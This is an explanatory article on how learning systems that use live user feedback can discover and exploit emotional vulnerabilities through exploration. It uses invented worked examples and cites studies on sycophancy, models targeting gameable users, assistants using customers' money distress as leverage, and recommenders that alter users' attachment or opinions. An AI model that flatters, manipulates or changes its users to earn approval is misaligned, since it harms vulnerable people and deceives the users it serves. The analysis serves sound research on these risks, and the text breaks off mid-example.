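# How systems that learn from live user feedback can find and use emotional vulnerabilities while exploring

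## How does a system learn from live user feedback, and what does it do when it explores?

Recommender systems, notification systems and many chatbots learn from their users. The software takes an action, such as showing a video or sending a reply, records how the person reacts, and shifts towards the actions that drew good reactions. Nobody knows beforehand how a given person will react, so the software must sometimes try an action partly to find out. Computer scientists call this exploration. They call choosing whatever looks best so far exploitation, without implying any moral judgement. Exploration is an ordinary and mostly useful part of machine learning, but some people react well to treatment that harms them. A system that tries enough actions on enough people can come across such a reaction and then repeat the treatment, although nobody designed it to.

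*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai made its chatbots, which play friends, mentors or fictional characters, more engaging. Suppose a user writes late in the evening that nobody has phoned all week. A language model (a neural network that writes text piece by piece) drafts four replies. One might ask about the week, another might suggest ringing a sister, and another might tell the user how much the character has missed them. A second network, the reward model, estimates how likely each draft is to keep the user chatting, and the app shows the draft with the highest score. The app logs whether the user answers or leaves, and the company can train its next reward model on that log without anyone having to specify what a lonely person likes to hear. In live tests, reward models trained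 on users' behaviour lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent and raised retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30 percent.

### The loop

In each exchange in such an app, the system receives a context (the conversation so far, the hour, whatever it has stored about the user), takes an action, and receives feedback. It then updates its policy, the rule that maps contexts to actions, so that later choices take the new result into account. The behaviour that counts as reward is called the feedback signal.

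*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a doctor as its running example. The doctor sees how a patient responds to one treatment but not how the same patient would have responded to the others. A learning system likewise gets data about an action only by trying it, which is why it explores.

The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. A bandit learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives only that action's reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and scores 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A contextual bandit first receives some features of the visitor, such as location or age. It looks for a good policy, meaning a rule that uses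 those features to choose a headline, because a headline that suits one reader may be terrible for another.

Full reinforcement learning also accounts for how actions change later situations. A bandit treats tonight's reply to the lonely user as separate from later interactions, while a reinforcement learner can credit the reply with what happens three messages later or the next day, including, in principle, changes in what the user wants.

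These models describe working products. Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the documented users of one family of contextual bandit methods. They consider the theory for single-decision problems essentially complete, at least for worst-case questions, but write that it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice for problems that unfold over many steps. The theory is therefore much less settled for a system that steers a whole conversation than for one that picks one notification at a time.

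### Three exploration rules

A system that always takes the action that looks best so far can get stuck on a worse one, as an example from Foster and Rakhlin shows. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better, with an average reward of 3/4. A greedy learner tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, action 2 gives 0 on its only trial. Its recorded average then stays at 0, so the learner never tries it again and gets 1/4 less reward per round, on average, than if it had chosen action 2.

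The crudest fix is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the action with the highest average, and with probability ε it picks one at random from all the actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the unlucky action 2 gets another random trial about once in twenty rounds, and two successes in a row raise its average from 0 to 2/3, above action 1's. The rule's weakness is that its random picks ignore past results, so at a fixed ε, an action that has failed a thousand times gets as many random trials as one that has failed once.

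Upper confidence bounds, or UCB, steer the trials towards actions with little data. For each action the learner computes

average reward so far + √(c / n)

and takes the action with the highest total. Here n is the number of times it has tried the action, and c is a constant that grows slowly with the number of rounds and actions. The square root works as a bonus for ignorance. With two actions, a thousand rounds and 95 percent confidence, Foster and Rakhlin's formula gives a bonus of about 0.60 after 100 trials and 0.30 after 400. An unfamiliar action can therefore win the round on its bonus alone, and it loses that advantage as data come in. There is no dice roll in the rule: the same history always produces the same choice.

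Thompson sampling chooses actions at random, but with weighted odds. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each action's true reward rate, draws one number from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) applies this method to a robot that speaks to people in public. Because the feedback is yes/no, the learner needs only two counts for each action, α and β, which define a Beta distribution. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β.

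Suppose both counts start at 1. An action with 50 successes and 50 failures then has a narrow distribution around 0.5. An action with one failure and no successes has a wide distribution with a mean of 1/3, yet its draw is still higher than the first action's about one time in four. Further failures would make this rarer, so the system would try the action less and less often.

Theorists compare these rules by regret, the total reward lost relative to always taking the best action. Over T rounds, Foster and Rakhlin's regret bound grows roughly with T^(2/3) for a well-tuned epsilon-greedy and with √T for UCB. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, those bounds are 10,000 and 1,000. By this measure, a good explorer finds high-reward actions quickly and wastes few trials on the rest, whatever the reward represents.

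### What counts as a good reaction

In a chatbot, the reward has to come from something the user does. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists thumbs up and down, heart reactions, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day. It treats these signals as practical proxies for satisfaction and does not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. As reward signals, Chai tried continued chatting, use of the button that asks for a different reply, and star ratings, which the app requested for 5 percent of replies. The method in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scans the user's next message for keywords, counting "thanks" towards the reward and "redo" against it.

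Users rarely give open praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. The model labeled 1.25 percent of the messages as praise or satisfaction, and 26.51 percent as another attempt with some correction or clarification.

Companies also collect comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same message and picks one. To turn the picks into scores, engineers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a hidden score s and sets the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at

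P(A over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people pick A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A leads by one point and 88 percent if A leads by two. If people pick A three times in four, A leads by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 points. Training a reward model on comparisons means adjusting the network until its score gaps fit people's choices, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

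*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that the formula uses only the differences between scores. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and adding ten points to every reply's score changes no prediction. A reply can rank first because the alternatives were worse, and its score does not show whether any of the replies did the user good.

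Unlike a comparison between two replies, a thumbs-up rates a single reply, and it comes only from users who choose to give one. Han and colleagues report that about one message in a thousand on Meta's assistant drew a heart. Their training labels treat a message without a heart as a 0, whether the user hated it or simply read on. In a comparison, both replies answer the same message from the same person, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A single reaction has no second score to subtract, so those effects stay in the data.

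*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which also concerns Meta's production chatbots, reports that users tended not to give a thumbs-up to clarifying questions, but to give one at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thanks and good night. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions from the type of use rather than the quality of the reply. A model trained on such data may learn as much about the moods in which people give approval as about which replies they approve of.

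### Exploration in a chatbot

A chatbot's possible actions are all the texts it could write, so it has no short list of actions for epsilon-greedy to choose from. Most of its exploration comes from random sampling. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software can pick the most likely token or draw one at random using those probabilities.

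In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used the same network both to explore and to exploit. While gathering feedback, they had it explore by drawing each token from the five most likely, so that the two replies in a comparison would differ enough for the choice between them to be informative. While measuring how good the model had become, they had it exploit what it had learned by always taking the most likely token.

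A system can use this randomness by generating several replies and selecting among them by score. Chai generated four and showed the user only the one its reward model scored highest, so this step mostly exploited what the reward model already predicted. The user's reaction then showed whether the prediction was right. Jin and colleagues drew 64 replies per prompt and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a training pair.

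Asghari and colleagues instead drew sixteen candidate replies for each prompt, had a hundred small networks predict the choice between every possible pair, and asked for feedback on the pair where the predictions disagreed most. When the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." and the most informative was "positive" against "Neutral." With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched what conventional training achieved with 200,000. A simulator built on a larger language model made all the choices, so the result concerns the algorithm's efficiency, not people's behaviour. Still, it shows that directed exploration targets the cases in which the system cannot yet predict what someone will favour.

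In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different whole versions of a model, compares clicks, time spent or return visits, and usually releases the version that does best. If each version is treated as an action, this is what Foster and Rakhlin call explore-then-commit, which means trying the options evenly for a while and then settling on the best. Engineers make the update by hand, but user feedback still determines which behaviour is kept.

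Companies have a legitimate reason to explore. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a Google short-video platform with billions of users. It explains that without exploration, people react only to what the system shows them, the system trains on those reactions, and the range of videos narrows. To counter this, the researchers reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. They also note that showing content the system is less certain about often reduces engagement in the short run, which gives a platform a motive to limit exploration.

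### Constant updating and periodic retraining

Systems vary greatly in how soon feedback changes them. Asghari and colleagues compared the main options. In offline training, every comparison involved replies from the original model, and they trained a new model at the end. In periodic training, they gathered 400 batches of 64 choices, trained a new model, used it to produce the replies for the next 400 batches, and repeated the cycle. In online training, the model changed a little after every batch of 64.

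Companies also differ in how often they update their models. Cursor's code editor suggests edits, and the company trains its models on whether programmers accept or reject them. It releases new models throughout the day and says most other providers do so every few months. For its coding agent, Cursor receives user feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. According to the teaching site Daily Dose of DS, Cursor can release a new version of the agent as often as every five hours, with automated tests before each release.

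Both schedules create a feedback loop: one version of a model produces replies, users react to them, and those reactions shape the next version, whether that takes five hours or five months. A slow schedule has the advantage of giving staff more time to inspect what a model has learned before it reaches everyone, but training still favors the replies that users reward. If a style of reply draws hearts in the spring, training on those hearts will make it more common in the summer release.

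### Reaction, benefit and vulnerability

According to Slivkins, the original application of bandit research was the design of "ethical" medical trials, which would yield useful data while minimising harm to patients. In *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, Weisenthal (2025) writes that exploration in a chatbot corresponds to randomisation in medicine, and that chatbot engineers, not the chatbots, are "constantly running some version of randomized-controlled trials".

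The chatbot's trial differs from a clinical trial in the outcome it measures. A trial of statins, the cholesterol drugs in Weisenthal's example, can count strokes, heart attacks and side effects, while the chatbot's trial measures how well the user liked the answer. If the people whose preferences trained the system favour diet and exercise, it will tend to recommend them, but those preferences don't change the odds that a statin prevents a stroke. Weisenthal grants chatbot engineers more freedom to experiment because the stakes in chat are usually lower, assuming the conversation doesn't involve health care or major life advice. That assumption is doubtful for a companion app for lonely people.

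People don't always benefit from what they like, so vulnerability here means a lasting trait or passing state in which a person reacts favourably to treatment that harms them. A frail person who recoils from a harmful message isn't vulnerable to it in this sense, and the system learns from their negative reaction to avoid it. A robust person is vulnerable to the same message if they enjoy it and it leaves them worse off.

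An emotional vulnerability can be a lasting trait, such as long-standing loneliness or a tendency to gamble compulsively, or a temporary state, such as grief in the week after a bereavement or tiredness after a sleepless night. A system needs per-user records to respond to a trait, because traits show up over a user's long history. A state shows up in the immediate context, such as the time of day or the wording of the last few messages, and it can affect someone who would have closed the app on any other day.

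Let r(x, a) be the average reaction to action a in context x, and b(x, a) the benefit to the person. The exploration rules above all estimate r but not b. For a recipe or a bus timetable, r and b mostly rise and fall together, so leaving out b does little harm. A vulnerability is a context in which some action has a high r and a negative b.

Under Chai's simplest labelling rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it at all. The rule would count an angry answer, or one from a user who stayed up until three in the morning because the character begged them not to go.

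People sometimes say that such systems probe their users. This is accurate in that the system tries something and records the response, but it doesn't imply intent. Epsilon-greedy draws a random number and compares averages. Neither it nor Thompson sampling contains any representation of loneliness or grief, and the update treats a favourable reaction from a grieving user like any other 1 in the log. The engineers may have asked only for longer conversations.

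## How can exploration find a weakness that nobody told the system to look for?

A hypothetical companion app chooses between two replies to a user who feels low. Reply A is honest. It sympathises but also suggests that the user may have misread a friend's silence. Reply B is clingy and flattering. The app's character says that nobody else understands the user and begs them to stay. The app counts a thumbs-up as 1 and anything else as 0. Ninety-eight percent of its users are ordinary, and two percent are vulnerable to B.

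| Users | Share | Approve of A | Approve of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| Vulnerable | 2% | 50% | 80% |

Every figure in the table is an invention, chosen for easy arithmetic. The rates stay fixed, and all users are equally active.

A learner that receives no information about its users can estimate only one approval rate for each reply:

A: 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 59.8 percent

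B: 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 40.8 percent

It soon drops B. Vulnerable users then get the honest reply almost every time, simply because the majority outvotes them.

Now the engineers add a feature, such as whether the user has written after two in the morning on most nights this week. They may want it only to improve the timing of notifications, but suppose for now that it identifies the vulnerable users perfectly. A contextual bandit can then keep separate average approval rates for flagged and unflagged users. Among flagged users, B gets 80 percent approval and A gets 50 percent, so the bandit gives B to that group and A to everyone else.

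*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. It has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. By these definitions, the bandit has an incentive to flatter vulnerable users but no intent to do so. The paper adds that discussing a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

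### How long the discovery takes

A careful analyst would want some evidence before accepting that flagged users favour B. The standard sample-size formula for comparing two rates, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36

trials of each reply, or about 40 in round numbers. With ε at 5 percent, epsilon-greedy makes a random pick in one interaction out of twenty, and half of those picks land on B. So 40 trials of B take 40 / 0.025 = 1,600 interactions with vulnerable users. Since those users account for one interaction in fifty, the app needs 80,000 interactions in all. At a million a day, that is just under two hours.

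This estimate is conservative. By that point A has had about 1,560 trials instead of 40, so about 20 trials of B would be enough for statistical significance. Epsilon-greedy doesn't require significance, only a higher raw average, and B has a 94 percent chance of being ahead after five trials. Five trials take 10,000 interactions, or about a quarter of an hour. Cutting ε to 1 percent would increase the original two-hour estimate to about ten hours, which is one reason to be cautious about limits on ε as a safeguard.

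This would barely show in the company's overall figures. Once every vulnerable user receives B, approval rises from 59.8 to 60.4 percent, leaving aside the few random trials. An A/B test would need about 105,000 interactions with each version to detect that change reliably, and the new version would then count as an improvement.

### How good the cue has to be

No real feature marks vulnerable people perfectly. Let q be the share of flagged users who are in fact vulnerable. Approval within the flagged group is then

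A: 0.6 − 0.1q

B: 0.4 + 0.4q

and B wins when 0.5q is greater than 0.2, which means when q is above 40 percent. The threshold comes from two gaps. Ordinary users prefer A by 20 points, vulnerable users prefer B by 30, and 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.4. If the flattery were subtler, so that ordinary users approved of it 55 percent of the time, their gap would shrink to 5 points and the threshold would fall to about 14 percent. Flattery that bothers ordinary users less can therefore spread on a much cruder cue.

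To raise the share of vulnerable users from 2 percent to 40 percent, a cue must be about 33 times as common among vulnerable users as among ordinary ones, by Bayes' rule. A sign that 60 percent of vulnerable users and 1 percent of ordinary users show would be enough, because 55 percent of the people it flags are vulnerable. The other 45 percent are ordinary users who now get flattery they like less. A weaker cue also slows learning. The two replies differ by only 7.5 points within this flagged group, so the same statistical test needs about 670 trials of B, which take about thirty hours instead of two.

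Several weak cues together can be as informative as one strong cue. Late hours, long sessions and frequent messages might each be only 3.2 times as common among vulnerable users as among ordinary users. If the three were independent within each group, seeing all of them in one user would multiply the odds that the user is vulnerable by about 33. In practice such signs overlap, so it would take more of them to raise the odds that much.

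Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, argue that vulnerability has no single marker and depends on context. For example, low impulse control matters for in-game purchases, and a bipolar person's greater appetite for risk matters for online gambling. Most behavioural data are proxies, and a model trained for another purpose can accidentally pick up a vulnerability through them. In their main illustration, people with depression engage more with sad and hopeless posts, and a platform's algorithm treats this as an ordinary interest and shows them more of those posts.

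Strümke and colleagues also report that models trained on such proxies tend to perform poorly as diagnostic tools outside the data they were trained on. This is only partly reassuring, because the bandit, unlike a clinician, doesn't need to know whether someone has depression. It only needs a group in which slightly more than 40 percent of people respond well to B, whether or not they share a diagnosis.

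The proxy need not be related to distress. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the approval of simulated users, some of whom were gameable, meaning that harmful tactics could lead them to give positive feedback. The models learned to target gameable users even when they made up only 2 percent of the population. Originally, notes about each gameable user described a gullible or dependent person, and the researchers worried that this made those users too easy to identify. So they ran follow-up experiments in which half the simulated users were gameable and the hints were different.

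In one experiment, the model could distinguish gameable users from the others only by their favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. It learned to use this cue faster than it had learned to use a description of the user as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful, which would slow its discovery of the harmful replies. If so, deleting explicit labels of vulnerability from users' profiles could make the model less careful while leaving other details that it can use to identify vulnerable users.

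In another experiment, the opening messages were identical for both groups, so the only possible cue was how the user responded during the conversation. Harmful behaviour appeared in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users. The system could therefore use the conversation to identify gameable users, though unreliably. Williams and colleagues expect these error rates to depend on how common gameable users are, and the invented app illustrates this. If half its users were vulnerable, B would come out ahead 60 to 55 without any cue, and every user would get it.

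### The harm of the trials and the harm of repetition

The learner takes about two hours to collect 40 trials of B, the flattering response, on vulnerable users. Once it switches to B, those users receive flattery in 97.5 percent of their 20,000 daily interactions, or 19,500 times a day. If the app had kept making random trials without ever acting on the results, they would have received it 500 times a day. The other 19,000 come from exploitation, which means choosing the response that has scored best so far.

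A single trial could still do harm, for example if B encouraged someone in a crisis to stop taking their medication. Flattery presumably does most of its damage through repetition, so the larger danger there is how the system uses the result of the trial.

The usual justification for exploration also fails here. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. Today's user may get a worse headline so that tomorrow's users get better ones. In the app, the vulnerable person who receives a trial of B bears the burden, and later vulnerable users are worse off because of it. Only the company reliably gains, because it receives more approval.

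### Random, optimistic and Thompson exploration on the same numbers

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, set out formulas for how many trials an exploration rule spends on the action with the lower reward. Lai and Robbins had proved that any learner that does well on every problem of this kind must, in the long run, try the worse action at least

ln(T) / K(p, q)

times in T rounds. Here p is the worse action's approval rate, q is the better one's, and

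K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

measures how easily data can tell the two rates apart. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling achieves this minimum rate. For UCB and several of its relatives, the guarantee is weaker: the main term is a constant slightly above 2, times ln(T), divided by the squared gap between the rates.

The table applies these formulas to one day of the invented app, which has 980,000 interactions with ordinary users and 20,000 with vulnerable users. It assumes a perfect cue and a separate learner for each group.

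| Rule | B given to ordinary users | A given to vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 5% | 24,500 | 500 |
| UCB (main term of the upper limit) | about 690 | about 220 |
| Thompson sampling (long-run rate) | about 170 | about 44 |

The UCB and Thompson figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates because they leave out constants that can matter over a single day. A later analysis, *Thompson sampling* (2026), proves that the actual count in a typical run follows the Lai–Robbins rate when the method uses Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, so the Thompson rate is a fair guide to typical runs in that version. In other versions, the count can grow arbitrarily slowly.

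A more efficient exploration rule is better for ordinary users because it spares them thousands of flattering replies that most of them dislike. But vulnerable users give honest replies a lower reward, so a more efficient rule harms them by sending fewer honest replies. They get about 44 a day under Thompson sampling, compared with 500 under the less efficient epsilon-greedy.

The efficient rules also discover the weakness faster. When both replies are new in a flagged group, UCB and Thompson sampling begin by trying them about equally often. Even a steady equal split would give each reply 40 trials within 80 interactions with vulnerable users. The app would reach that point after 4,000 interactions with all users, which takes about six minutes.

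Thompson sampling tries a flattering reply in a small, newly flagged group because it has so little data on that reply there. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), the algorithm still picks an action with two successes in five trials about 18 percent of the time against one with 600 successes in 1,000, but it almost never picks an action with 400 successes in 1,000.

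Epsilon-greedy's logs create a different risk. In the earlier example, where the learner had no information about its users, epsilon-greedy's random picks still give B to vulnerable users about 500 times over a million interactions. Thompson sampling would try B only about 190 times in total, including about four times on vulnerable users. If engineers later add the night-time feature and retrain on the old logs, the epsilon-greedy log will contain ample evidence that flagged users like flattery, while the Thompson log will contain almost none. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes epsilon-greedy as the most common exploration strategy in recommender systems, so such logs were not rare.

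### Does the learner only give people what they prefer?

Approval data can't show whether the app is exploiting a weakness or meeting a need. Vulnerable users approve of B four times in five, so a defender of the app could say that it has done nothing wrong, that personalisation is meant to cater to minority tastes, and that calling this taste a weakness is paternalistic. If B were a reply in short, plain sentences and the 2 percent were people with dyslexia, every number would be the same and the outcome would be good. The defence depends on whether, in conversations like these, users benefit from the replies they react to favourably.

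*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that higher engagement means users are better off. It models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want overall. Even a platform that wants to maximise their welfare can observe only their engagement. In the model, some content changes raise both engagement and welfare, while others raise engagement but make users less happy.

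In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. They rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful, but felt sadder when conversations with them ended. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological and social health. A system that optimises for early reactions would therefore overrate this style, even when judged by users' own later ratings. However, the lack of a benefit doesn't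 prove harm, and the participants were adults from the general population.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that after three weeks with a chatbot designed to affirm their views, people were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The affirmed group spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave objective advice.

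That result also suggests that the example of the invented app may understate how many ordinary users favour flattery. If most people prefer the flattering reply, the learner will give it to everyone without needing a cue. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise reports that participants rated sycophantic replies 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use the model again, although such replies could impair their judgement.

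The closest real parallel to replies A and B is *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), a study in which 284 American adolescents and their parents read two conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it gave similar advice but reminded the pupil that AI has no feelings. The adolescents, aged 11 to 15, more often preferred the chatbot that claimed to care. Those who did had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other chatbot or liked both. A preference for this style therefore goes along with signs of vulnerability, and a learning system would need such a link to find a cue. But the adolescents only read transcripts, and the study did not test whether the style they preferred harmed them.

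Other findings are more reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to a measurably sycophantic model made people's choices more accurate on average where there was a right answer, and found little evidence that users' choices push AI towards more distorting forms of sycophancy. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails. They rated an assistant told to put accuracy first lower for respect and satisfaction than an ordinary one, but they didn't give the ordinary one significantly higher ratings when it was told to flatter more. The reward for extra flattery may therefore level off quickly for the average user.

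However, averages like these are of little use for detecting a rare vulnerability. Naveed and Fain's policy study had 200 participants across four versions of the assistant, so a minority of 2 percent would be about one person per version, and no test could pick out that person's reaction. A company with a million interactions a day has enough data to detect how such a small minority reacts.

### Would it be safer not to explore?

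Switching off exploration to keep the system from finding the weakness can leave ordinary users with worse replies, because a greedy learner can get stuck. If it tries each reply on them once, there is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent chance that the honest reply, A, fails and the flattering reply, B, succeeds. Every ordinary user then gets flattery, which most of them like less than honesty.

It also does not reliably protect vulnerable users. In the flagged group, the same learner settles on B immediately with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent and on A with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent. In the other half of cases, the two replies tie and the comparison continues.

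Variety among users can also replace deliberate trials. Bastani and Bayati (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that with two actions and sufficiently varied user features, a greedy learner's regret grows at the best achievable rate. Raghavan and colleagues reached a similar result for models in which expected reward is a weighted sum of features. This works because data about one kind of user help predict how others will respond. Suppose the app already gives B to people who ask for a devoted romantic character, and among them approval is highest late at night. The model can infer that B would please other late-night users too, and it gives them B because B looks best, not as a deliberate trial. These proofs need strong assumptions, including features that vary at random. Language models can explore more simply, through the random sampling of text,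 which was the only form of exploration in Williams and colleagues' training method.

A system can also start out with the harmful habit. Carroll and colleagues note that models trained to imitate human writing learn from text that contains manipulation. Naveed and Fain cite evidence that people's recorded preferences can favour replies that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. A model trained on such records may flatter users as soon as it is deployed, and a company that then forbids exploration collects no evidence about alternatives to flattery.

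Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, show that some models need little discovery to exploit a vulnerability. They gave 15 language models the role of a company's chat assistant and a hidden goal, such as getting the customer to take one of two options. When a customer of an invented airline said that money was extremely tight, one model used this as a reason to take a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. Without the hidden goal, the same model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble as leverage. Across the nine open-source models, telling the assistant about money trouble raised the rate of such replies by 10.4 percentage points more than telling it that money was no issue.

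None of those assistants learned from the customers' reactions. The customers stated their situation, and the models could already use it. Exploration might even correct a habit like that if customers reacted badly to it, just as it stops the invented app from flattering ordinary users who dislike flattery. The app's vulnerable users approve of the flattery, so more exploration would only confirm that it wins their approval.

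## Can a learning system change its users to earn more reward?

In the invented companion app, approval rates stayed fixed, and no reply made an ordinary user vulnerable. But real people change with what they read and whom they talk to. If clingy replies make someone more attached to the app, a system rewarded for later approval may earn more reward by changing its users than by serving them as they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

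### A loss now for a gain later

In this example, which also uses invented figures, an ordinary user of the app gets one reply on each of two evenings. On the first evening, the user approves of the honest reply, A, 60 percent of the time and of the clingy reply, B, 40 percent of the time. A leaves the user unchanged, while B leaves them attached to the character. An attached user approves of B 90 percent of the time and of A 50 percent of the time.

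| First evening | Second evening | Expected thumbs-ups |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| A | B | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| B | A | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| B | B | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 |

A bandit that treats each evening separately gives A on the first evening, and the user never becomes attached. A reinforcement learner that adds up both evenings chooses B both times, because this earns 20 fewer points of approval on the first evening but 30 more on the second.

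A learner's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. Many systems also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. B then earns more if 0.4 + 0.9γ is greater than 0.6 + 0.6γ, which is true when γ is above two thirds. With more evenings to come, B would earn more even if the attachment were much weaker. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved a general version for a simple class of problems in which one action can permanently change how a person judges things. If the system can get a higher average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, making the change always earns more over a long enough horizon.

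A standard method called Q-learning can find the better plan without any concept of attachment. For each situation s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of all the reward still to come. After each trial it moves that estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation)

where r is the immediate reward. All the app needs is a record of which reply the user got yesterday. The learner finds that B scores 0.9 after an evening of B, and this value feeds back into its estimate for the first evening, where B rises to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3.

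The system first has to try B on unattached users, which it does by exploring. Epsilon-greedy with ε at 5 percent gives B at random to 2.5 percent of them, or 25,000 in a million, which is plenty. But suppose attachment took five clingy evenings in a row and approval rose only after the fifth. Random picks would produce such a run about once in 100 million tries. Undirected exploration therefore finds quick changes easily but hardly ever finds slow ones, unless the intermediate steps also raise the reward.

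### A news recommender that polarised simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans study a system that recommends news articles one after another. Its situation is a record of how the user reacted to recent recommendations, its action is the next article, and its reward is a click. They argue that this description also needs a variable for the user's interests and opinions, which the system cannot see. For example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

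They draw a causal influence diagram to find out what the system could gain by affecting that variable. In this graph, arrows run from causes to effects, squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. One path, which the designers want the system to use, runs from a recommendation to the recorded clicks and then to the reward. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, then to the reward. If a variable lies on a path from a decision to a reward, the system may be able to raise its reward by altering that variable. This is called an instrumental control incentive.

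Such a path shows only that tampering is possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering learnable if affecting the user's opinions would raise the expected reward. They say a trained policy tampers if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. This definition doesn't require intent, and it includes harmless cases, such as a music service that plays a listener some difficult jazz because people grow to like it.

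In the experiment, they simulated users who see 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75 percent. This rule is a simplified version of what happened in research where exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

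Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles earns the recommender 12 clicks on average. Showing 7 right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones earns about 18.

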